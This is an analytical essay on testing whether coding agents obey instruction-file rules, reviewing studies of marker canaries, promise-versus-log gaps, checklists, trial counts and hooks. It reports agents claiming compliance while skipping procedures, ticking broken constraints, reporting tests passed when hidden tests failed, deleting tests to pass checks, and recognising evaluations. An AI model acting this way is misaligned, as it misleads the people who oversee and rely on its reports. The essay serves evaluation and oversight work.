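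## Do marker canaries, promises and self-checks give better evidence?

People who can't read a model's internal state can still watch what it does and read what it writes about its own work. Some add a marker canary, a trivial rule whose effect should show in every reply. Others ask the model to promise to follow the rules, or to confirm afterwards that it did. These checks at least concern the model's conduct, whereas a code word only shows what it can repeat.

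### What a marker canary tests

One marker tells Claude to call the user "Mr Tinkleberry", and another tells it to speak like a pirate. If the team adds the first to its instruction file, every reply becomes an applicable occasion, meaning a point where the rule requires or forbids something. If the model then uses the name, the file almost certainly caused it, because the model would be unlikely to choose that name by itself.

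The marker is an unusually easy rule to follow, though, because it takes no effort, conflicts with nothing and applies at the same point in every reply. The testing rule is harder because it delays the commit and applies at only one point in a long piece of work.

The marker can also mislead, whether it is present or missing. After twenty replies that use the name, the model may keep using it by continuing the pattern, even if the file is no longer in its context. It may also drop the name for a harmless reason, such as drafting a formal document.

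Users who watch for the first reply without the name usually treat it as an early warning. They reason that the marker is in the same file as the other rules, so whatever weakens it, such as a long context or competing work, should weaken the other rules too. They also think that because the marker is so easy to keep, the harder rules have probably failed by the time it disappears.

That last step undermines the argument. A miner's canary was useful because gas affected the bird before it affected people. If the model stops following harder rules first, and the marker is easier to keep up than the testing rule, the marker will still appear when the model starts skipping tests, and its disappearance will come too late to warn anyone.

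The early-warning argument seems to be untested. A test would have to track the marker and some ordinary rules in the same sessions, then check whether the model breaks those rules more often after the marker disappears. The closest experiment carefully measured only a marker.

### A marker in 1,650 coding sessions

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used a configuration file to tell Claude Code to begin every new or modified function (a named block of code) with the comment `// @tracked`, giving an internal audit system as the reason. After each session, a program checked those functions for the comment. The study covers 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the functions on a template for building websites.

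As an ablation, some sessions ran the same tasks without an instruction file. None of the 1,669 functions from those sessions had the comment, so the file caused the comment when it appeared in other sessions. With the rule near the top of a 250-line file, Sonnet added the comment to 67.7% of functions and omitted it from the rest, although the rule is too simple to misunderstand.

McMillan varied four features of the instructions: the length of the file, the rule's position in it, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contained a contradictory rule. None had a detectable effect. Adherence was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. It was 63.7% without the contradictory rule and 64.1% with it. The results are evidence that length and contradiction have no effect. For position and the number of files, they only make an effect of more than about six percentage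 points unlikely.

The result for length conflicts with Anthropic's advice to keep each file under 200 lines, but the result covers only one very simple rule and files of up to 500 lines.

The task made a much larger difference:

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a page that reports the site's status | 1.0 | 82.6% |
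| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |
| Reorganise an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |

A team that tested its marker while adding a button would badly overestimate how often the model keeps it when reorganising the sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code, which might explain the low figure, but it also differed from the others in many other ways. McMillan declines to generalise from it.

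### What a missing marker means

Adherence also fell within sessions. On average, each additional function was associated with 5.6% lower odds of the comment appearing, where the odds are the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance is 80% for one function, the odds are 4 to 1. Ten functions later, the odds would be 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance.

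That average combines tasks with very different patterns. The odds fell by about 17% per function in the dashboard task and 4.5% in the sidebar task, while the login task had no steady trend. The decline also varied by file type. In the dashboard task, Sonnet marked 98% of the functions in component files (the building blocks of a page) when they were among the first three in a session, but only 14% when they came sixteenth or later. Adherence stayed high throughout in page and layout files. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data and says that it needs independent replication.

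These results show that the first missing marker is a poor warning sign. Sonnet left out the comment at least once in 65.7% of the sessions with an instruction file, and the median first omission came at the fourth function. It still marked 55% of the functions that followed, so the first omission didn't mean that the model had lost the rule for good. A user who restarted at the first omission would restart most sessions, often soon after they began.

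To see whether the comment harmed the work, McMillan also checked whether code from sessions with more comments passed a larger or smaller share of the task's tests. The correlation was weak (0.10) and no longer detectable once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks. This result doesn't support using a marker to gauge quality, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship. Passing tests is also different from following other rules.

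McMillan leaves open whether the adherence rate carries over to more demanding rules, such as an instruction to run the tests before reporting that a task is complete. The rate differed even between two models from the same company. With the same file, Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7% of functions and Opus 4.6 marked 54.9%. Each session was also a single request, so the study can't show what happens over a long conversation, where people usually watch for a marker to disappear.

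### Does keeping one rule predict keeping the others?

A marker would be more useful if models kept all their rules at similar rates. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, provide the broadest evidence on this, because they studied instruction files from real projects. They took 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made in 268 projects, and matched each one with the version of the instruction file in force at the time.

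Checking them took several steps:

1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. It classed 6,552 as explicit, concrete enough to act on, and checkable from the files in a commit.
2. For each of these, a second model wrote ten candidate checking programs and ten test cases. Each test case paired an invented commit that followed the instruction with one that broke it.
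3. The researchers accepted a program if it passed at least two test cases and another program largely agreed with it. This gave them programs for 4,123 instructions.
4. They ran each program on the commits to which its instruction could apply. Only 2,053 instructions had any.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never, leaving only 8.3% that they followed some of the time.

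The split rules out agents following each rule about 60% of the time. But because the figures pool all the projects, they don't show how well one rule predicts another in the same file. One kept rule would be an excellent guide to the rest if agents kept every rule in some projects and none in others, but a poor guide if most files contained both kept and broken rules.

Evidence from controlled tests favours the mixed file. In DriftBench, models broke limits on resources about eight times as often as they broke prohibitions, even though a single brief can contain both.

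### How far to trust the split

Many of the rates are based on very little evidence. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 26.3% of instructions had exactly one, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%.

Small samples alone can't produce a split this sharp. If agents followed each instruction 60% of the time, independently on each commit, the chance of following it either always or never would be 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%, over three commits and about 9% over five. Yet among the 819 instructions with at least five applicable commits, agents either always or never followed 86.2% of them.

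Faulty checking programs could account for some of it. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of the accepted programs, only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common error was treating an example as a requirement. If a file illustrates a naming convention with one particular file name, the program may require that exact name. Such a program would repeatedly fail an agent that followed the instruction, so agents may have regularly followed some of the instructions they were recorded as never following.

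Copilot averaged 66.0% and Claude Code averaged 52.2%, and the difference remained significant when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. But the agents were working in different projects under different rules, so the difference may be due more to the rules than to the agents.

Even an accurate rate would show only that behaviour fits a rule, in Quine's sense. Instruction files often describe conventions that the existing code already follows, so an agent could comply by imitating that code without reading the file. McMillan could rule this out because the comment never appeared without the instruction. Voria and colleagues observed past commits and had no comparison set in which the same agents did the same work without the rule.

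### When a rule has nothing to apply to

A rule about naming Python functions doesn't apply to a commit that changes only a settings file. A program that looks for violations will find none and report that the agent complied. Voria and colleagues call this "empty compliance", and it is a serious risk with automated checks. Of their 4,123 accepted programs, 62.3% reported compliance when given a commit that touched no relevant files.

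Counting cases where a rule doesn't apply as compliance can make a poor record look excellent. Suppose a rule applies to 10 of 100 commits and the agent follows it in 4 of those 10. Its adherence is 40%, but counting the other 90 commits as compliant raises the figure to 94%.

To prevent this, the researchers ran a program only on commits that touched a relevant type of file, which they inferred from the program's test cases. This filter is rather coarse. If the test cases for the migrations rule contained Python scripts, the rule would be treated as applying to every commit that touched a Python file, even if the commit had nothing to do with the database. The agent would get credit for leaving alone a folder it had no reason to open. Voria and colleagues accept that their figures probably include some empty compliance, which raises them. Programs stricter than the instruction lower them,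 and nobody knows which error is larger.

Some rules leave no trace in a commit. The researchers give the example of an instruction to run the linter, a program that checks code style. The instruction is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent obeyed it. In the running example, a commit likewise doesn't record whether the agent ran the tests beforehand or staged the files by name. Of the team's three rules, this study could have included only the migrations rule.

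A marker canary avoids these difficulties because it applies to every reply and leaves a visible trace each time. But that also makes it unrepresentative of rules that apply once in a session and leave no trace in the finished work.

### Asking the model whether it complied

When work leaves no trace in the answer, a user can ask the model to confirm that it was done. One user of the forum LessWrong described requiring a model to write the line "I reread CLAUDE2.md". This line is a marker canary in the form of a statement, so its appearance shows only that the model followed the instruction to write it. To reread the file, the model has to open it again, and only the session's record can show whether it did.

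A spontaneous mention of a rule is slightly better evidence. In McMillan's study, Sonnet explicitly acknowledged the `// @tracked` instruction in 112 of 1,150 sessions. It added the comment to 72.0% of its functions in those sessions, compared with 62.8% in the sessions where it didn't mention the rule. Even when it acknowledged the rule, then, it left the comment out of 28% of functions. Silence was a poor sign of disobedience, since the model mostly complied without mentioning the rule.

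Checklists written after the work have a worse record. In DriftBench, Kruthof compared the checklist at the end of each answer with what the proposal contained. In 229 cases, the proposal departed from a constraint that the checklist listed. The models had marked the constraint as met in 223 of those cases and flagged the departure in none.

The models ticked 97.4% of these broken constraints, so a tick was almost worthless as evidence that a constraint had been kept. Even if the models ticked every constraint they kept, a tick would be only 1.03 times as likely for a kept constraint as for a broken one. Many of the departures in DriftBench were mild, so some of the ticks may reflect a generous reading of the constraint. But a user who relied on the checklist would have had no warning of the broken constraints that were ticked.

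A model can make these mistakes without lying. If it wrongly believes a proposal satisfies a constraint, it will make the same mistake when it fills in the checklist, because it uses the same interpretation both times. Wittgenstein made this point when he distinguished obeying a rule from thinking that one is obeying it.

An agent's final report can also mislead by omission. Lee and colleagues' *Unfinished-Bench* didn't rely on that report, because its program would detect an unauthorised payment even if the agent never mentioned it.

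### Promises compared with tool logs

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares what models promise with logs of what they did. In the motivating example, an auditor asks an assistant to open fifty files individually. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty with a single batch command. Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which the model says it is following the procedure, minus the share in which the log shows that it did.

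In the main experiment, six models each had fifty files to check. Shin presented the task in four ways and ran each combination ten times. The table shows the average share of files that the models read individually, with the wording that Shin quotes for each version:

| Model | "check these files" | "deadline tomorrow" | "as a senior auditor" | "do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
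| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |

Shin's main result, shown in the first column, is that no model read any file individually in the default version. According to Shin, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of these sessions but never followed it.

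Whether these were broken promises depends on what the default prompt said. The only wording Shin gives is "check these files", which doesn't ask the model to read them one at a time. If that was the whole request, a batch command was a reasonable way to carry it out, and the 0% measures a preference for batch commands, not disobedience. Claude's agreement suggests the prompt did contain a procedure, but the paper doesn't print the full text.

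The other columns don't resolve the doubt. Three models read every file separately after a reminder about a deadline, which contains nothing about reading files individually and, if anything, should encourage shortcuts. The quoted phrases alone can't explain this.

The last column is the most useful because its wording clearly forbids batch reading. With that wording, the models read about 66% of the files individually on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that some models disregard an explicit procedure, but not that all of them do.

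Two follow-up experiments are ambiguous for the same reason. After one correction from the user, all 30 sessions with the default wording followed the procedure. That would be unsurprising if the correction was the first clear statement of what the user wanted. Removing the batch tools raised individual reading from 0% to 74.7%, but without those tools the model could do little else.

### Why models kept one procedure and skipped another

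Shin's other tasks are more informative because the procedure was part of the task. In one, the models had to record their reasons for each decision, and they did so in 97% of sessions. In another, they had to find personal data, mask it, and only then analyse the files. They followed that order in 4% of sessions, even though the task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. The same six models took part in both, so testing only the first procedure would not have shown how badly they would do on the second.

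Shin's explanation is that training rewards models for giving detailed reasons but not for performing steps in a set order. The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiments didn't measure how much training had rewarded each procedure. A simpler possible explanation is that a model can record a reason in the reply it is already writing, whereas masking the data is an extra step before the main work. Mittal's results with formatting instructions suggested a similar difference.

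The study has other limits. Shin is its only author, and the models are several generations behind those now in use. With 2,031 sessions, the largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample size can't make up for an ambiguous prompt.

### Does training make the gap inevitable?

Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable when training rewards a model only for its text. The argument begins with a sound observation. If the reward depends on the text alone, two models can write the same text and earn the same reward while behaving differently:

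| Model | What it writes | What it does | Reward | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Promises to read each file | Reads each file | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B | Promises to read each file | Uses a batch command | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The reward favors neither A nor B in training, so equal rewards don't by themselves imply a gap. If training produces B with probability q and A otherwise, the expected gap is q, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

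The conclusion that there must be a gap requires a reason why training would lead to B. The reason given in the last step is that behaviour "favours shortcuts" because they use fewer resources. That is plausible, particularly if training penalises long or resource-intensive runs, but it is an empirical claim about training and doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

The proof also assumes that models writing the same text behave differently in ways that matter to the user. If the difference is whether they keep a promise, the proof is circular, because it assumes its own conclusion that models sometimes break promises. If the difference is something else, such as how thoroughly the model reads each file, the proof doesn't show that models break promises.

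Still, training based only on text can't be relied on to make a model do what it says. As Shin acknowledges, the theorem doesn't cover training that also rewards what the model does.

### Can a reader detect the gap from the text?

Shin's second theorem states that nobody can detect the gap from text alone, however skilled the reader. It relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let B be the model's behaviour, Y its text, and f(Y) any judgment that a reader forms from the text. Then:

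```
I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)
```

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that a reader can't extract more information about the behaviour than the text contains, though the text may still contain some.

A model's report can easily contain some information about what the model did. Suppose half of a model's reports are detailed and half are vague, and the model read every file individually in 90% of the sessions with a detailed report and 30% of those with a vague one. Someone who never sees the reports can do no better than guess every time that the model read each file individually, and will be right in 60% of sessions. Someone who reads the reports would be right in 80% by guessing "yes" for the detailed ones and "no" for the vague ones.

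The theorem avoids this by defining the gap on a leftover quantity, which is the behaviour minus the best prediction from the text. Given that definition, it is unsurprising that the text can't reveal the leftover. Even so, the proof also has to assume that the leftover is statistically independent of the text.

For a yes-or-no question such as "Did the model follow the procedure?", that assumption is very strong. If compliance counts as 1 and non-compliance as 0, and p is the chance of compliance given the text, then the leftover is 1 − p if the model complied and −p if it didn't. In the example, the leftover is 0.1 or −0.9 for a detailed report but 0.7 or −0.3 for a vague one, so it depends on the text. It can be independent only if p is the same for every text, which makes the text uninformative, or if the text always determines the answer. The proof therefore reaches its conclusion only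 by assuming that the text is uninformative. All that remains is the weaker claim that a reader can't be certain when the same text could accompany either behaviour.

Shin also had nine people read the text of 29 sessions, without the logs, and sort the sessions into genuine, partial and false compliance. The raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. The model had followed the procedure in 15 of the sessions, and by majority verdict the raters recognised none of them. People can therefore do badly at this task, but these raters weren't experts and may simply have been too suspicious.

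Six language models given the same texts were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and the best reached 60%. Shin compares this with the 33% expected from random guessing among three categories. A stricter baseline is to call every session compliant without reading anything, which would be right in 15 of 29 cases, or 52%. By that standard, most of the judges got little or nothing useful from the text, and the best did only slightly better. Twenty-nine sessions are too few to show whether better readers would succeed. An auditor with the tool log wouldn't need to infer the answer from the text, because the log records which files the model opened and how.

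## What evidence would show that the rules were followed?

To find out whether a model follows its loaded rules, a team has to give it tasks that the rules apply to and record what it does. The instruction file in the running example has three rules, and each needs its own test. For each rule, the team has to define a violation, set tasks in which the model could commit one, and keep a record that the model can't alter. The team then has to repeat the tasks with that rule removed or changed.

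### Defining a violation

Anthropic advises users to write instructions that are "concrete enough to verify", such as "Run npm test before committing" instead of "Test your changes". The team's rules are fairly concrete but leave some details open.

An agent might run one test file instead of the whole suite, or run the suite and then change the code again before committing. It might also commit after a test fails, which still obeys the rule because the rule only requires running the tests. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents follow the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributors. It likewise counted a required check as done if the agent ran it, even if the check failed. A team that wants a failed test to stop the commit would need to put that in the rule.

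These are possible definitions for the three rules:

| Rule | What counts as a violation | Task that creates an occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before every commit | The agent commits without running the full suite after its last edit | Fix a small fault and commit the fix |
| Never edit files in the migrations folder | A script that was there at the start of the session changes at any point | Lengthen a database column that an old script created |
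| Stage files by name | The agent runs a command that stages every changed file | Commit one fix while an unrelated change sits in the project |

The team should settle these definitions before it sees any results, and score each rule separately, because a single pass mark for all three would hide which rule the agent broke. Plannotator describes HANDBOOK.md, a 2026 benchmark in which agents had to follow long company policies. The best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of trials when one missed requirement failed the whole trial, but scores rose sharply when the researchers allowed one miss.

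### Creating occasions to break the rule

As with empty compliance, a session that never touches the database can't test the migrations rule. The column task can test it because the quickest fix, changing a number in the old script, would break the rule. The staging task includes an unrelated change for a similar reason. An agent that stages everything will commit that change too, and it will be visible in the commit.

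Some agents will fail before they reach the point where a rule applies. Yang and colleagues included projects that ban AI contributions, where an agent can comply only by declining the work. They gave an agent credit only if it said it was declining because of the project's policy, so an agent that produced nothing because it couldn't solve the problem got none. Likewise, a session that ends without a commit neither keeps nor breaks the testing rule, and the team should count such sessions separately.

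### Recording what the agent did

A commit doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests, how it staged the files, or whether it edited an old migration script and then restored it. The team therefore needs a record of the agent's actions.

For the testing rule, the team could replace the test command with a small program that runs the tests and logs the time and a fingerprint of the code. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it. If the last logged fingerprint doesn't match the committed code, the agent edited something after its last test run. For the staging rule, the team needs a log of the commands the agent ran.

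Command logs have gaps too. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) counted file edits by particular tool events, and warns that a model could make the same edit through the shell without triggering those events. The team should compare the log with the files, ideally after every command.

An agent can also satisfy a condition in a way that defeats its purpose. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) notes that agents are known to pass checks by deleting or editing the code under test. An agent that deletes a failing test and then runs the rest has met the team's condition, so someone should also look at changes to the test files.

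The agent's own report can't replace these records. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks and scored the results with hidden tests. In 11 of the 36 steps OpenAI's Codex took with a file of rules, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its report was accurate about the tests it had written itself.

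### Comparing different versions of the file

Suppose the agent runs the tests before committing in 19 of 20 sessions. The rule may have had nothing to do with it. To find out, the team can repeat the same tasks with other versions of the instruction file:

| Change to the file | Explanation that the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|
| Remove the testing rule and keep the rest | The agent would have run the tests anyway |
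| Replace the rule with an irrelevant line of the same length | Any extra text would have had the same effect |
| Change the rule to "Run the tests after every commit, not before" | The agent reacts to the mention of tests, whatever the rule requires |

If the agent runs the tests first in only 3 of 20 sessions without the rule, the rule made a large difference. If it does so in 18 of 20, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may be ignoring the rule, or it may be ready to follow the rule but already run the tests first by habit.

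The altered rule can separate these possibilities, because only an agent that acts on the file will switch to testing after the commit. ICLWorld used three versions of each rule for a similar reason. The team should try altered rules in a disposable copy of the project, since an agent that follows them will sometimes do things the team doesn't want.

Dhuri's study shows why it helps to test an irrelevant text as well. Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with no file and 67.7% with the rules file, but 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules must have mattered. Two rules conflicted on these tasks. One required idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the keys, while the other three agents kept to the task, as the hidden tests required. Codex's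 low score therefore reflects which rule it followed. A team should look for such conflicts in its own file before testing.

Everything except the file should stay the same between versions, but the tool's built-in instructions and even the model can change. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that updates change these instructions, often without explaining why. If the tool updates itself between the runs with the rule and the runs without it, the update could cause the difference in results. Dhuri asked Google's coding agent for one model, but the agent recorded two models over 62 steps. The team should alternate between versions of the file and record which release and model produced each result.

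### Following a file and benefiting from it

Many studies of instruction files measure whether the files help an agent finish its task, which is different from whether the agent follows them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured both in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). They ran four agents on 300 established programming tasks and on 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents worked with no file, with an agent-generated file, or, on the new tasks, with the developers' file.

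The agents generally followed the instructions. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because projects that name uv in their files are probably also set up to use it. But agents also ran more tests and used more project-specific tools with an instruction file than without one.

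The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it slightly, again not significantly, and raised costs by 20% on the established tasks and 23% on the new ones. The agents had followed the files to little benefit, so a team that looked only at success might wrongly conclude that agents ignore instruction files.

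In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found a similar split in an ablation with 288 scored runs. Claude Code and Codex worked on real tasks from three projects with no guidance, with the full instruction file in every session, or with pages of guidance that they could open when needed. Claude Code solved 53% to 56% of its tasks and Codex solved 53% to 59%. Guidance had no detectable effect on either agent.

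One project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. There, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per session without guidance, 2.44 times with the full file and 1.67 times with the optional pages, which contained the same text. Claude Code seems to have heeded the warning, but the evidence is weak because it comes from four tasks, one of which showed no reduction, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the planned analysis.

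Khatri also found that a task can be informative for one agent and useless for another. On six of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, one agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, while the other always succeeded or always failed. A temptation to break a rule may likewise be informative for only some models, so the team should first run its tasks without the rule on each model it uses. If a model never edits an old migration script even without the rule, then not editing one with the rule is very weak evidence that it follows it.

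### When a rule opposes the model's default

Rules are most informative when they require something the model wouldn't otherwise do. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested such rules on five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. Each model was given the same question twice, first with an ordinary instruction, such as to choose the correct option. The second instruction was to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct number.

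Their measure is the instruction-following failure rate:

```
IFFR = P(correct answer under the conflicting instruction
         | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)
```

It counts only questions that the model answers correctly under the ordinary instruction. Otherwise, a model that couldn't answer a question correctly would appear to obey when it chose a wrong option.

On three multiple-choice datasets, the smallest model's failure rate ranged from 71% to 96%, and the largest model's from 0.5% to 4%. A model choosing at random among four options would fail 25% of the time, so the smallest model kept answering correctly when told not to. But on one arithmetic dataset, the largest model gave the ordinary answer more often than the next largest did.

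A low failure rate is weaker evidence in the arithmetic tasks, because a model that returned neither the correct number nor its double would not count as failing, even though it hadn't done what it was told. The team should likewise check both that the agent avoided its default and that it did what the rule requires.

The team could apply the same measure to the staging rule. If the agent stages everything in 16 of 20 tasks without the rule, and still does so in 4 of those 16 with it, the failure rate is 25%. But Farajidizaji and Raina used settings that made the answers repeatable, whereas coding agents vary from run to run. An agent that ignored the rule and staged everything in a random 80% of runs would seem to obey in about a fifth of those 16 tasks, so the team should run each task several times both with and without the rule.

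*Inverse IFEval* (2025) lists eight kinds of instruction that oppose what models learn in training, such as telling them to write code without comments. A team could add a harmless rule like this to its instruction file to test whether the file can override any default. As with a marker canary, success would be weak evidence that the model follows the other rules.

The bans that Yang and colleagues studied create a much sharper conflict, because the agent has to refuse the work the user asked for. In one condition, the researchers copied the ban word for word into AGENTS.md, which the agents load automatically. Loading the rule had almost no effect on whether the agents contributed. Three of the four never declined, and Codex with GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs.

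### How many clean trials are enough?

An agent that breaks a rule in one session out of ten will often get through a short test without a violation. If p is the chance of a violation in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Trials, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
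|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An agent that breaks the rule almost half the time could still pass five trials in a row. After 20 trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be 10%, since an agent with that rate has a 12% chance of passing all 20. A single violation raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 22% for 20 trials and 8% for 60.

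The formula works for any event that never occurred in the runs. In one test, an agent never declined banned work in 30 runs, and Yang and colleagues noted that its true rate of declining could be as high as 11.6%. The formula gives 9.5% because it applies the whole 5% allowance for error to the upper limit, whereas they split it between the upper and lower limits.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the team watches three sessions with 20 commits each, and the agent runs the tests before all 60. If the commits were independent, the bound would be 5%. But an agent that has run the tests once may keep doing so because the earlier commands are in its context. If the first commit determines what happens in the rest of the session, the team has only three trials, and the bound is 63%. The safest approach is to count each session as one trial and call it a violation if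 any commit breaks the rule.

Researchers also have to account for observations that aren't independent. Dhuri's 11 misleading Codex reports came from only four projects because later steps built on earlier ones. Dhuri therefore declines to estimate how often the behaviour would recur. Voria and colleagues calculated one rate per instruction before comparing groups, because commits made under the same file share its instructions.

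The trials also need to cover a variety of tasks. Sixty sessions of the same task can put an upper limit on the violation rate only for that task, and McMillan's marker experiment showed how much adherence can differ between tasks. Khatri recommends adding tasks rather than repeats, and estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference in success rate would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeats are still useful, although Khatri says they barely help. In Khatri's simulation with 17 tasks, going from 3 repeats to 10 raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%.

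Each rule needs its own trials, because 60 clean trials of the testing rule are not evidence that the agent follows the migrations rule. One session can count as a trial of both rules only if it gives the agent an occasion to break each. If the team calculates a separate bound for each of the three rules, it has three chances to be wrong, so it would need 80 clean trials per rule instead of 59 to be 95% confident that all three violation rates are below 5%.

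### How a question can act as a reminder

A canary question about a real rule repeats part of that rule just before the model starts work, which may change what the model does. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of effect by adding one sentence to AGENTS.md, saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. In another condition, they quoted the rule itself. The table shows how often agents disclosed that AI had helped, where a project required it:

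| Agent | No addition | General reminder | Rule quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 37% | 77% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 14% | 20% |

Quoting the rule made a large difference for three agents and none for the fourth. Part of the effect came from the agents seeing the rule at all, because they rarely opened the policy files on their own. The general reminder contained no rule, so its effect is closer to that of a canary question. Each figure is based on about 30 runs, so small changes could be noise. Neither the quoted rule nor the reminder helped much with rules that required agents to run checks. A team can't assume that a canary question is harmless for one rule just because it was harmless for another.

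Forked probes, as in DriftBench, keep the question out of the working conversation, so it can't influence the model's work. A simpler solution is to ask only after the work is finished. The answer then shows what the model can recall at the end, and asking can't affect what it did earlier.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may also recognise a question such as "What is the code word?" as a test. Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 evaluations and 333 ordinary uses and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

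Those models answered a direct question about a finished transcript. The study didn't measure whether a model thinks about being tested while it works, or acts differently if it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, but such a difference may not affect what a model does.

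Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of a test changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers adjusted models' internal awareness of a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that they haven't noticed.

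*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A model may have less reason to behave differently in a test of how it stages files, but the team can't rule out that it does.

Ordinary-looking tasks reduce the risk that the agent will recognise a test. The team can take real faults from the project's history, describe them as a colleague would, and leave out any mention of rules or tests of the model. It should also hide the software that runs the test. In three of Dhuri's runs, an agent listed the running processes, and two of those lists included the command that controlled the experiment. The team can also compare its results with logs from everyday sessions. If the agent stages files by name in every test but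 in only half of its ordinary commits, it may be recognising the tests, or the ordinary work may be harder.

### What hooks and automated checks can show

A hook that blocks edits to the migrations folder protects the old scripts, but it also means that their contents can't show whether the agent followed the rule. The scripts will be unchanged whether the agent obeyed the rule, never tried to edit them, or tried repeatedly and failed.

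In Dhuri's experiment, three agents met situations where a forbidden action was tempting, such as a request to a service that the project had marked as off limits. A gate in front of the service blocked and logged forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden action in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. Because the gate stopped every attempt, only the number of attempts could show whether the file had an effect, and there were too few to tell.

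In runs with the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 cases, which shows that the gate is useful. But because of an error in the experiment script, Dhuri has no matching runs without the gate for the rules file or for no file, so we can't tell whether the rules would have worked without it.

Automated checks that send work back for correction also make it harder to tell how well a model follows rules on its own. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that stores users' corrections as rules for later tasks. On one benchmark, three models given the relevant rules as text had violation rates of 50% to 85%, and adding automatic checks and corrections lowered each rate by 15 or 16 percentage points. The lower rates measure the model and the checker together. To measure the model alone, the team has to score its first attempt, before any automatic correction.

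After a block, the agent is also in a new situation, because the error message reminds it of the rule. In Yang and colleagues' study, a single message naming the missed requirement led each agent to run the required checks in at least 84% of the cases where it had skipped them. To avoid this reminder during a test, the team could set its hook to record a forbidden edit without blocking it, again in a disposable copy of the project.

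In ordinary work, the team should keep the block, because protecting the database matters more than learning about the model. But it needs to test the hook too. Plannotator suggests trying one action the control should allow and one it should stop. The team should also try editing an old script through the shell, in case the hook watches only the usual editing tool. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly notes that some review steps record a rejection but don't prevent the agent from continuing.

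### Testing whether a rule is internalised

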